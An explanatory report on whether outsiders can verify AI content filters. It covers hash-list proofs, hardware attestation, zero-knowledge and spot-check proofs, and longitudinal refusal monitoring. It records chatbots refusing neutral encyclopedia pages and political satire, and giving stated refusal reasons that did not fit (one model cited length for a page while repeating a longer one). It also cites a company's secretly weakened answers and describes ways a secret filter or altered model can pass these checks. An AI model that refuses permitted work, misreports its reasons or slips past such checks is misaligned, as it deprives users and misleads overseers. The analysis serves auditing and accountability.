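Under the overlap rule, a government could not add a picture just by pressuring the organization in its own country. But the rule also drops every genuine abuse image that only one organization knows about, so it strengthens the at-most guarantee by weakening the at-least one. Users could not have checked that Apple followed the rule, since their phones held only scrambled values. Apple said that an outside auditor could confirm it, but users would then have had to trust the auditor.

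If people had compared root hashes, they would have detected a special list for one country or person, but not whether the list everybody shared contained political pictures. Educated Guesswork adds that Apple's claims of verifiability depended on outsiders being able to reverse-engineer the phone's software, because Apple had not disclosed its perceptual hash.

Forged matches were another weakness. Thomas and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers made different pictures produce the same perceptual hash. Someone could alter an abuse image until its hash matched a protest photo's, then submit it to both organizations, whose staff would approve it in good faith. Apple's second hash and human reviewer should have caught the resulting false matches, but both checks took place inside Apple.

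The most damaging objection was about governments. Scheffler and Mayer report that civil society groups feared the system would quickly expand to other kinds of content, especially under foreign pressure. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering, the plan would have let governments enforce many types of scanning. Apple replied that it would refuse such demands, but a company finds it harder to refuse once it has built the tool, as BT discovered in the Newzbin2 case.

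Two of the critics, Kulshrestha and Mayer, published an academic design for the same task in 2021, in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*. That August they wrote in the Washington Post that they had built a system like Apple's and concluded that it was dangerous.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 it told a child safety group that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance, which was essentially its critics' argument. No proof of what was currently on the list could have answered that argument, because it was about what a government might order later. But a public proof could have made it harder for Apple to obey such an order in secret.

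### Three proofs about a hidden list

In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three protocols that would let the public check parts of a system like Apple's. They describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing designs, though they do not think technology alone can settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it.

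One protocol certifies that outside groups approve the service's list. The groups examine and sign the list, and users' devices refuse any list without the required signatures. Because the groups approve readable hashes and the devices hold scrambled ones, a certificate is useful only if the service can also prove that it scrambled exactly the approved set. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open software, tags the protocols' code under zero-knowledge proofs and BLS signatures. BLS lets several signers combine their signatures into one short value, so a device need not store a separate signature from each group.

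The greater burden is the time people spend reviewing images. At five seconds each, a million images would take one person about 35 weeks of full-time work, though a group that had collected the images itself would need to review only the additions. Users have to trust these groups, although they no longer have to trust Apple to compute the overlap correctly. If every group whose signature the device required gave in to pressure or was fooled by the same forged image, the certificate would still be valid.

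Another protocol proves that a particular lawful item is not on the list. Somebody names a picture, such as a famous photograph of a protest, and the service proves its absence to anyone who cares to check. With the scrambled list described above, this could work as follows:

1. The service publishes g^B, where g is a public value, which ties it to its secret number B without revealing B.
2. It computes h^B for the named picture's hash h, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same B.
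3. Anyone can scramble h^B in the usual way and confirm that the result is not in the list whose root the service has published.

Proofs of absence take little computing time. A single operation took 76 microseconds on the server that Thomas and colleagues used in their tests. At about three operations per picture, the service could produce proofs for 10,000 pictures in two or three seconds. These proofs would also expose the forged abuse image, because they depend on the hash and not on what the approving groups saw.

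But the proof of absence covers only pictures that somebody thought to name, so a different photo of the same protest could still be on the list. The service also cannot answer every request, since an offender could submit his own images and learn which ones the police had not yet found. If the service decides which requests are legitimate, it can refuse the awkward ones, though refusing to prove that a well-known news photograph is absent would at least look suspicious.

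The remaining protocol notifies users of false matches after a delay, because immediate notice would help offenders test images against the list. It is meant for systems like Apple's, in which the phone never learns whether a photo matched. The parties are the service and the user whose photo it wrongly matched. The main ongoing work is keeping a record of each match until the notice is due.

Such notices could be powerful evidence. Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. If so, a service with a billion accounts would expect about one mistake every thousand years, and a dozen notices about photos of the same demonstration would be very hard to explain innocently. However, users are notified only if somebody classifies the match as false. If a government had the photo added and the reviewers treated it as a correct match,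 the user might never hear about it.

### Signed entries and two kinds of auditor

In 2023, Thomas and colleagues at Google described a system that blocks the item or warns the user, and never reports the result to the service. The user therefore learns of a false match at once and needs no delayed notice. They compared eight earlier proposals and found that none, including Apple's, proved where an entry came from, that everyone faced the same list, or that an auditor could reconstruct the list. That assessment of Apple's proposal seems a little harsh given its root hash, though they may have been judging only the matching protocol.

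The design separates the enforcer, the service that runs the list, from the curators, who decide what is harmful. A curator signs the hash of each item it adds. The enforcer can require several curators to agree before it includes an item. It encrypts their signatures and sends them to the device with the scrambled list. When the device finds a match, it decrypts the signatures and checks them. If a signature is missing or invalid, the device treats the item as harmless.

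This last rule gives an at-most guarantee that no AI company currently offers. The device blocks only what a curator has signed for, so the enforcer cannot add an entry on its own. The guarantee depends on the device's software following the rule. Thomas and colleagues suggest committing to that software in the same public tree as the list, so that the enforcer cannot give one user a special version without leaving a trace.

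The enforcer can show that everyone has the same list by adding a hash of each version to an append-only log. Each device then checks that the hash of its own copy matches the latest entry. Witnesses can countersign the log. The consistency holds only within a stated period, because the list has to change as curators find new material. An enforcer might try to exploit this by switching rapidly between lists for different kinds of users. Auditors can look for such switching by comparing the log's timestamps with a rule on how often the list may change.

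Signatures can also expire. A curator would then have to renew its approval regularly, and an entry that nobody was willing to renew would stop working.

The design has two kinds of auditor. Privileged auditors, who see the original images or files, can scramble the hashes themselves, check the signatures, and confirm that the list on people's devices contains exactly the items they inspected. Unprivileged auditors, such as journalists, see only public data and whatever a user gives them. If a user gives them a blocked picture and the curator's signature, these auditors can verify that this curator listed the picture.

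Thomas and colleagues found no way to stop curators from signing something improper, so they model curators as "covert" adversaries, a cryptography term for people who will cheat if they expect to get away with it but do not want to be caught. This describes a charity or a company with a reputation to protect reasonably well, but it poorly describes a state agency that openly considers criticism of the government harmful, because exposure would not embarrass it. The design partly addresses this by letting a device ignore curators its owner does not trust.

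Complaining can also endanger a user because it reveals that he had the item, which might be a leaked document that his government wants to suppress. Thomas and colleagues suggest going through a journalist or court that conceals his identity, or using an anonymity service. They admit that the arrangement assumes users will complain and that complaining will work. If complaining does not work, they write, the system carries significant risks of censorship.

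In the faster of Thomas and colleagues' two versions, the device stores the whole list. With one curator's signature per entry, 50,000 entries take about 4.9 megabytes and a million take about 98. Each additional signature adds 64 bytes per entry, so a million entries with three curators would need about 226 megabytes. Checking a photo's hash takes a recent phone under 0.2 milliseconds, plus a round trip to the server. The other version keeps the list on the server, which needs 183 milliseconds of computing per check for about 54,000 entries and 1.4 seconds for about 870,000. The researchers take no position on whether anyone should deploy either version.

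Cryptographers have since worked on building approval into the matching itself. *Laconic PSI on Authenticated Inputs and Applications* defines private set intersection on authenticated inputs, meaning inputs that a party cannot make up, and suggests moderating encrypted messages as one use. In its protocol, the message representing the list stays the same size however long the list is, so devices might not have to store a large file. The public would still have to trust whoever authenticates the entries.

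### What carries over to an AI classifier

All these designs rely on the list being finite, so that a privileged auditor with enough time can look at every entry. Nobody can check a classifier this way. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible messages of 20 tokens, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, there are still far too many sensible ones to review. A new entry in a hash list blocks one picture and its near copies, whereas adding a few hundred training examples to a classifier blocks a range of messages whose boundary nobody has written down.

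Thomas and colleagues limit their proposal to known content for similar reasons. Detecting new harmful material usually requires a classifier, near-duplicate matching or human review, and they say these methods need either direct access to the content or additional safeguards against false matches. They believe only a few content types, such as phishing and child abuse images, have the curated lists and auditing that even the simpler system requires.

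Outside groups could still approve a classifier's categories. Suppose an AI company promised to add a category only with the signatures of a biosecurity institute, a press freedom organization and a consumer group. It could not then add "criticism of public officials" to its official list without persuading all three or visibly breaking its promise. But the signatures would not show that the company had trained the classifier to catch only what the categories describe.

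The groups could go further and approve the labeling guide and training examples. One way to do this, modeled on Apple's overlap rule, would be to count an example as harmful only if two organizations under different governments had independently labeled it so. This would make it harder for either one to quietly add a political category, though the classifier would still extrapolate from the approved examples in ways that neither intended. The organizations would also disagree far more often than they do about child abuse images. Laws on those images are fairly similar across countries, but governments differ widely over what counts as extremism or disinformation.

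A company could also apply the overlap rule to the blocks themselves, blocking a message only when two classifiers trained by separate organizations both flagged it. A secret category in one classifier would then have no effect unless the other shared it. But if each classifier caught 95% of dangerous messages and their mistakes were independent, the pair would catch only about 90%. That rate would probably be unacceptable to a company worried about biological weapons, but the company might accept it for categories such as hate speech, where missing one message is less serious.

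Proofs of absence carry over less well to classifiers. A company could use the kind of zero-knowledge proof that Liang and colleagues describe to show that its committed classifier scores each of, say, 1,000 lawful texts below the threshold. The texts might include party manifestos, news reports about strikes and reviews critical of the company's products. At the speeds the researchers estimate for the smaller models, the proofs would take 11 to 16 hours if each text had 512 tokens.

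Proving that a photo is not on a blocklist is useful because people share the same photo many times. Chatbot users write their own questions, so proving that a filter allows one text does not show that it allows others on the same subject. For example, a classifier that allows a newspaper's report on a strike might block "How do I join the strike?"

Suppose that, after the company had committed to its classifier, outsiders drew 1,000 texts at random from a large collection of texts about strikes. If the classifier passed all of them, the outsiders could be 95% confident that it would block fewer than 0.3% of the collection. That would be good evidence against a secret ban on discussing strikes, but the outsiders would learn nothing about how the classifier treats other subjects, or strikes in a language missing from the collection.

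Even a perfect result would apply only to the classifier, not to the rest of the system. Google's design avoids this problem because the user's device does the blocking and ignores unsigned entries, but a chatbot's user doesn't have that control.

Delayed notice may be the easiest of these ideas for an AI company to adopt. Anthropic could have told users after 30 days which of their answers it had weakened, instead of hiding its limits on Fable 5 completely. An attacker who adjusts his wording after every refusal would then have had to wait a month between attempts, although he could still have sent thousands of variations at once and compared the notices later. An honest researcher whose work had gone badly would at least have found out why.

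## Can users check that the declared filter is the one running?

Users can partly check this. With suitable hardware, a user's device can verify in milliseconds that a known filter program handled a particular request, and iPhones already send some AI requests only to servers running listed software. Cryptographic proofs can provide similar assurance without requiring trust in the hardware, but they are too slow for live chat. Spot checks take much less computation but are easier to cheat. None of these methods prevents a company from running the declared filter as promised and adding a second one elsewhere.

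### A signed statement from the hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area of memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. The hardware hashes the program when it loads, and this hash is called the program's measurement. In a step called attestation, the hardware can then sign a statement containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone who knows which measurement to expect can use the statement to check remotely which program is running.

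Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied attestation to filters for AI agents. They had in mind developers who advertise a filter, which they call a guardrail, and then skip it or run an altered version. Their system works like this:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. The enclave loads the wrapper, and the hardware records its measurement m.
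2. The developer then loads the agent, including its private instructions. The measurement does not cover the agent.
3. A user sends a request x. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and gets a response r.
4. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r), and the hardware signs a document containing m and d.
5. The user checks that the signature traces back to the hardware platform, that m matches the measurement of the published wrapper, and that d matches the request they sent and the response they received.

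The check on d stops the developer from attaching a genuine document to a different answer. The system produces a new document for every request, so reusing an old one would not work either.

Jin and colleagues tested the system on Amazon's cloud with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, and the other was Loki, a program that checks factual claims by searching the web.

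| Step | In the enclave | On an ordinary server | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Writing the response, chat prompts | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Writing the response, factual questions | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and the user's check took 5. The enclave therefore delayed a chat reply by about a second. The times varied a lot between requests, so the exact percentages mean little.

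The server for the enclave cost $0.192 per hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for the very small server it was compared with, mainly because the enclave has to keep the whole software environment in memory and so needs a bigger machine. A company that already rents large servers would probably see a much lower ratio.

The researchers also tried to fool the user's check by changing a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times. The check caught every attempt. These trials confirm that the software performs its checks correctly, but the researchers did not attack the hardware.

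A valid proof does not show how good the guardrail is. Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in the test, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and write instructions that get harmful answers past it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

The test left room for quiet widening because Llama Guard did not run inside the enclave. The wrapper called it through an outside service, so the attestation covered the call but not the classifier. If the service had switched to a version retrained to catch political speech, m would have stayed the same. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services. A company could close this gap by running the classifier inside the enclave and including its weights and threshold in the measurement.

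### Servers that an iPhone will refuse to use

Users' devices can check a signed document after every message, which few people would do themselves. Apple introduced the best-known service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for the phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company enters the measurement of every software release in an append-only public log. Before sending a request, the phone obtains the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read or filter it.

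This gives the log the kind of enforcement that browsers provide for website certificates. Outsiders can see straight away that a new release exists, but they may have to wait to inspect it. Apple promised to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant update becomes available if that is sooner.

Private Cloud Compute also makes it hard to treat one customer differently. The phone removes identifying details from the part of the request that Apple's routing machines can read, and an outside company relays the request so that Apple does not see the phone's internet address. Apple designed this to stop attackers from sending a particular person's data to a compromised server. It would equally hinder a company that wanted to send one journalist's questions to a server with a stricter filter.

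On June 8, 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centers. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reported that the new version of Siri uses a custom model with 1.2 trillion parameters, built on Google's Gemini technology and running on Nvidia chips. Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only releases it has approved. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised to publish all the binaries (the programs in the form machines run) and to give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. It also said that the Google version would move "gradually" toward the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users had less protection than the design describes.

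The service is designed to protect privacy and doesn't limit what Apple may filter. If Apple put a ban on some topic into a logged release, every phone would accept it. Researchers who searched the published binaries would have a fair chance of finding a list of forbidden words, but a refusal trained into the model would be much harder to find. Apple says it publishes the operating system, applications and other executables, but doesn't mention model weights.

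*PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, repeated the cryptographer Matthew Green's point that it was unclear how much of the machine-learning software Apple would release. The firm had built an attack that swaps a model's weights while the software loads them. Apple says that it protects model files against alteration in the same way as code. That should stop an outsider from swapping the weights, but it would not stop Apple from choosing different weights for the next release.

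### Proving the calculation

The company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show what score its committed classifier gave a live message, just as it could for a set of test texts. This proof does not depend on any hardware maker. The company could keep the weights secret, but it would have to publish the classifier's general design, such as the number and size of its layers.

Checking every addition and multiplication would take as long as running the model, and would reveal the weights. Many current systems avoid this with a method called the sumcheck protocol, which Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe. Suppose the company claims that a formula h, added up over every combination of m zeros and ones, comes to H:

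H = Σ h(b₁, b₂, …, bₘ)

The company first sends a shorter formula q₁ in one variable, which should be the same sum with b₁ left open. The checker confirms that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = H, picks a random number r₁, and asks the company to justify the value q₁(r₁) in the same way. Each round removes one variable, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds and ends with a single value of h to check. If the company began with a false total, the random numbers make it extremely unlikely to end on a true value. The checker uses this method to work back through the model one layer at a time, from the result to the user's message and the committed weights.

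The proofs take much longer to make than to check. Sanjaya and colleagues ran an earlier system, zkGPT, on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, proving the computation for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds the machine took to generate the response. Their own system divides the model into 12 parts and proves them at the same time, with shared commitments to the values that pass between neighboring parts. This cut the proving time to 30.6 seconds, and checking took about 0.3 seconds.

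*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses a published Merkle root of the model's weights as an input to every layer's proof, so the company can't prove its results with a different model. For the smallest GPT-2, Wang projects that proving would take about 14 minutes if the company proves the layers one after another, or two minutes with 12 graphics processors. Wang intends the design for audits, random samples and important single decisions, and leaves live conversation to other methods, such as attestation.

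Proving only the classifier, and not the much larger main model, would still be expensive. These figures are for the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, about as many as a small classifier. At 30.6 seconds per message, a service that wanted to prove its classifier's verdict on a billion short messages a day would need about 354,000 of those 192-core machines. It would need far more for Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters.

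Proving only the blocks is more realistic. If the service blocked 0.05% of messages, the rate in Anthropic's trial on Sonnet 4.5, it would need 500,000 proofs a day, which would take about 180 machines if each message were 64 tokens long. Real messages are often longer and take more time to prove. Sanjaya and colleagues' best time for 256 tokens was 88.5 seconds. A large AI company could still pay for this.

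Some classifiers, including some of OpenAI's, are harder to separate from the main model because they read its internal activations. To prove that such a classifier received the right activations, the company would also have to prove the part of the main model's computation that produced them. An older system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds on one graphics processor to produce a proof for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, and Siri's new model has about 170 times as many parameters.

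### Spot checks on a committed calculation

That timing comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), which proposes checking a small random part of the calculation instead of proving all of it. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights. When it answers a request, it also commits to every internal value the model computed. The checker waits for both commitments before picking a random path through the network, starting at the output and choosing one neuron in each layer until it reaches the input.

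For each neuron j on the path, the company reveals its value aⱼ, the values aᵢ that feed into it and the weights wᵢⱼ that connect them. The checker then tests whether

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

where φ is a fixed function that is part of the model's design. A company that had secretly used another model would have committed to values that don't fit the published weights.

On Llama-2-7B, committing to the internal values took 5.8 milliseconds, and the checker took about 12 milliseconds to verify a path. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. The method distinguished the chat version of Llama-2 from the version it was trained from, even though their weights were very similar. The researchers also tried to forge internal values that would fit both a false output and the committed weights, and failed in about 3.5 million path tests.

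The formal argument assumes that a cheating company runs a different model and honestly records what that model computed. The assurance is weaker if the company runs the right model but falsifies one internal value and calculates everything after it correctly. If that value is in a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting it. The checker would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching the false value. At 3.4 megabytes each, those paths would total about 42 gigabytes.

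Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem, but say their argument extends to classifiers with a yes-or-no output, because a cheat can only flip the answer. That seems optimistic, since a single false value deep inside the classifier might be enough to change the answer. Every check also reveals some of the filter's weights, which could eventually help attackers evade it. The researchers suggest adding zero-knowledge techniques, though this would be somewhat slower.

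Random checks can deter large-scale cheating even if each check is unlikely to detect it. If a company runs an undeclared model on thousands of requests a day and customers check a random share of them, somebody will probably catch it. Customers have far fewer chances to catch a filter that acts only on questions about one strike.

### Running the answer again

The most direct check is to repeat the computation on a trusted copy of the model and compare the results. But the same model can give different answers to the same question even when the company has switched off deliberate randomness. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the result, and that order depends on how busy the server is. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same request produced 80 different answers.

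Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to tell this noise from a real change. A language model gives every possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The noise comes from a random number generator with a known starting value, or seed. A checker with the same seed can recreate the noise exactly, so only rounding differences in ℓᵢ remain. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. When one did not match, the checker measured how far the company's token fell short of the checker's own choice. Rounding normally changes the result only when two tokens are almost tied, so a large gap suggests that the company did something else.

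The researchers used this to look for companies that save money by storing a model's weights less precisely, with only 4 bits per number. They could identify such models almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. Subtler changes were harder to detect when the company and the checker used different chips. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the checker can run the finished answer through the model in a single pass.

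Re-running answers should be unusually good at revealing secret filters, although Karvonen and colleagues did not test this. The checker repeats the declared computation from the declared inputs, so anything else that changed the answer should show up as a mismatch. That includes an extra line in the system prompt, an adjustment to the activations or a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic described three methods for the hidden limits on Fable 5, all of which change what the model writes. An auditor who re-ran a weakened answer without them would probably have noticed a mismatch.

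Anthropic estimated that the limits affected 0.03% of traffic, so an auditor checking random answers would have needed about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one weakened answer. The auditor would also have needed a trusted copy of the model, the exact settings and access to customers' conversations. Ordinary users can't run this check on Claude or ChatGPT, because the companies keep the weights secret. They can run it on openly available models that other companies host, and Karvonen and colleagues checked several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way.

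### Why a valid proof can accompany a secret filter

Suppose a business offers a news assistant with proof-of-guardrail, and the public guardrail blocks help with weapons and nothing else. The business also privately instructs the assistant to claim it knows nothing about a strike at one of the business's suppliers. When a user asks about the strike, the assistant replies that it has no information. The guardrail finds nothing dangerous in the reply, and the hardware signs the document. The signature, measurement and hash are all correct, even though the assistant applied a secret filter.

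The system is working as Jin and colleagues intended. They wanted developers to be able to keep their agents private, because system prompts can be trade secrets. The attestation establishes that

r = f(x, s)

for the public wrapper f, the user's request x and some secret agent s. An agent can be written to say almost anything, so for nearly any response that the guardrail allows, there is some s that would produce it. The proof therefore excludes only responses that the guardrail would have stopped. A polite refusal is hardly ever one of those.

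| What changes | Does the user's check still pass? |
|---|---|
| The developer edits the guardrail's code | No, the measurement is different |
| The developer edits the response after the hardware has signed | No, the hash is different |
| The developer tells the agent to avoid a topic | Yes |
| The company behind the agent's model trains it to refuse more | Yes |
| The service that hosts the classifier retrains it | Yes |
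| The app rejects the request before it reaches the enclave | There is no document to check |

Proof-of-guardrail guarantees that the declared filter ran, but not that it was the only filter. Zero-knowledge proofs and spot checks have the same gap if they cover only the classifier. A company could promise to attach a proof to every block, so that a block without one would look suspicious. But it could still restrict other requests without raising suspicion by having the main model write the refusal, or by sending the request to a weaker model without saying so.

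### Measuring everything between the user and the answer

An at-most guarantee would require checking every component that could change the request or the answer. The user's device would encrypt the request directly to the enclave, as iPhones do, so that no machine on the way could read it and filter by topic. Inside the enclave, the measurement would have to include the system prompt, the main model's weights, every classifier and threshold, the fallback rules and any program that edits finished answers. If the system could pass the request to another model, that model would need an attested enclave too.

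The measured program must also reject unlisted settings after it starts. A program that downloads its threshold from the company every morning has the same measurement whether the threshold is 0.9 or 0.6. Apple forbids its servers from loading additional software while running, but a filter can change through data as easily as through code. In proof-of-guardrail, the agent is loaded after the measurement.

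*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes enclaves for the services that pass requests between customers and AI companies, notes that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". A measurement is therefore useful only if outsiders can inspect the source code and build exactly the same program from it. They would look for any path that could send a request through an undeclared filter. This is manageable for a small wrapper but much more work for a chatbot's entire software. Secret parts, such as the classifier's weights, could be withheld from the public if the source code showed where the program used them and an auditor inspected the files.

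Many businesses reach a model through several intermediaries, any of which may change the request or the answer. *AEX* (2026) proposes adding signatures and linked hashes to these exchanges so that customers can tell which changes they agreed to. This could identify the company that made a change, but it would not show what happened on the AI company's own servers, where most filters run.

Web searches are another weak point, because no measurement of the chatbot's software will reveal whether the search engine it relies on hides certain pages.

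Even if a company measured all of its components, somebody would still have to question the main model to find out which topics it was trained to refuse, because measuring the weights fixes them in place without showing what the model avoids. The measurement makes those tests much more valuable because it can protect against "fairwashing", a practice mentioned by Anchuri and colleagues in which a company gives auditors an unbiased model and its customers a biased one. If testers and customers receive attestations with the same measurement, and the measured program cannot distinguish between the two groups, the test results apply to the model that customers are using. The results remain valid until the measurement changes, when the testers have to start again.

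Of these systems, Private Cloud Compute comes closest to this arrangement because it already has logged software, direct encryption and protection against singling people out. To make it a check on content filters, Apple would have to log every model, prompt and threshold, explain what each one does, and let outsiders test the exact model its customers use.

### Trusting the hardware makers

Attestation moves some of the user's trust from the AI company to the maker of the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the evidence is only as reliable as the design of the enclave and the manufacturer's system for signing attestations. If the signer vouched for a false measurement, by mistake or under pressure, every user's check would still pass. Amazon was the signer in the proof-of-guardrail tests, and it also owned the servers.

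The arrangement is weakest when the company under suspicion also vouches for the hardware. Apple designed the chips in its original Private Cloud Compute servers, wrote the software and published the log. It tried to compensate by photographing the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, and by having an outside observer monitor later inspections. For the servers at Google, Apple keeps an append-only record of all the hardware and requires at least two independent manufacturers to vouch for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. The system combines Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Google Cloud says that the software on the host machines is open source and that the two companies developed it together.

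Having two manufacturers makes cheating harder because a cheater would need to corrupt or deceive both. But their signatures confirm only which software is running. Apple decides what that software does, and its phones will not accept anyone else's software.

Physical access is another difficulty. Cloud customers usually rely on enclaves to protect their data from whoever operates the machines. An AI company with its own data centers is the operator, and has unlimited physical access to the hardware. Apple acknowledges in its threat model that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat some of the protections, and designs its defenses to make this expensive and easy to detect. An AI company could give users stronger evidence by running its models in a second company's data center, on a third company's chips. Google makes its own AI models, chips and cloud servers, so it would have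 to use other companies' data centers and chips to offer the same separation.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because a user can check one without trusting any machine except their own. They are slow, but that matters less when checking a single refusal. A company could rely on attestation for everyday traffic and, when a user disputes a block, take a minute or two to prove that the committed classifier scored the message above the threshold.

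## What can repeated testing from outside detect?

Outside testers can detect a large rise in refusals on a subject their tests cover. They will usually miss a filter that is narrow, that weakens answers instead of refusing, or that affects only certain accounts. They can rarely tell why a system changed. Outside testing needs only an account and money for the answers, whereas commitments, logs and proofs all depend on the company publishing something.

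The tester writes a probe set, a fixed collection of prompts, and sends it to the system at regular intervals. The wording has to stay the same, or a change in the results might come from the prompts. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the tester should repeat each one. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, put the number of repetitions needed for a reliable result at 15 to 25. The tester then applies a fixed rule for what counts as a refusal and compares each round with earlier ones.

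Repeated testing can detect a change in a filter only if someone recorded the filter's behavior before the change. As Metaxa and Engler point out, testers can't go back and ask last month's chatbot a question that nobody asked at the time.

### AI Watchman

The most detailed public example is AI Watchman, which Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built and described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They sorted the 421 topics into 52 categories and collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about them, reasoning that neutral encyclopedia text should rarely trigger a filter. They used a fixed version of each page so that later edits would not affect the results, and machine-translated all the pages into Chinese.

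Every two weeks the system asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model to repeat each text. DeepSeek received the texts in both languages. The system also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation classifier once a week. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained an error code or a listed phrase such as "I can't repeat".

| System | Refused or flagged, all pages | Refused or flagged, topics censored in China |
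|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese text | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek, English text | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Few users ask a chatbot to recite a long article, so these rates are a poor measure of how often people meet a refusal. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. It gave this reason for refusing to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, although it had repeated a longer page more than 380 times.

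AI Watchman also detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of September 2, GPT-5 began refusing the pages "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", raising its refusal rate in the abortion category from 0% to 20%. GPT-4.1 reached 30% in the same category about a week later. On September 3, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication.

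These percentages come from very few pages. If two pages make up 20% of the abortion category, it has ten pages. The Israel topic probably has about the same number, so the jump from 20% to 60% would be four more refused pages.

Dai and colleagues checked the abortion result by sending some of the prompts to GPT-4.1 another 100 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time. It never repeated "Abortion" as asked, and refused explicitly 88 times. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds, and it never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". If GPT-4.1 had been refusing "Anti-abortion movements" 75% of the time all along, there would have been only a 1.6% chance of no refusals in three earlier rounds, so GPT-4.1 probably changed. The evidence for GPT-5 and for the Israel pages is weaker, because the researchers report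 no such check for either.

The Texas bill may be unrelated to the rise in GPT-5's refusals. Its refusals cited "detailed medical instructions or dosages", which would also fit a general tightening on medical advice, though a model's stated reason is poor evidence of the real one. Metaxa, who helped build AI Watchman, and Engler add that GPT-5's refusal rate was back to its earlier level a week later. They now write only that refusals on Israel "may have" increased.

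Newer models have since superseded the three chat models in the study. Monitoring apparently continues. In August 2026, Metaxa and Engler said AI Watchman runs every week on hundreds of topics, but they cited only its 2025 findings.

### Ten models and ten governments

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post and is funded by Meta through an independent trust, ran a broader test in March 2026 on ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It published the results that July in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place, it picked four targets: a named leader, an office, an institution and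 the government as a whole.

The testers used seven requests, including a protest flyer, a satirical limerick and a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target deserved support. They sent each version five times and obtained 13,524 responses. Human reviewers labeled a sample, and the Board used it to build classifiers that sorted the rest. The classifiers agreed with people 97% of the time on a separate set of 390 responses.

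The models refused to write 14% of the flyers and limericks about the permissive group and 34% of those about the restrictive group. They refused 41% of requests for opinions in both groups. Nearly all requests involving violence failed in both groups.

The gap varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of the flyers and limericks for permissive places and 59% for restrictive ones. For Llama 4 Maverick the figures were 0% and 30%, while GPT-5.2 refused about as often in both groups. The per-model figures need some caution because the Board's report is inconsistent about Gemini 3 Flash. According to the text, it refused none of these requests, but according to a table, it refused 25% of those about Taiwan.

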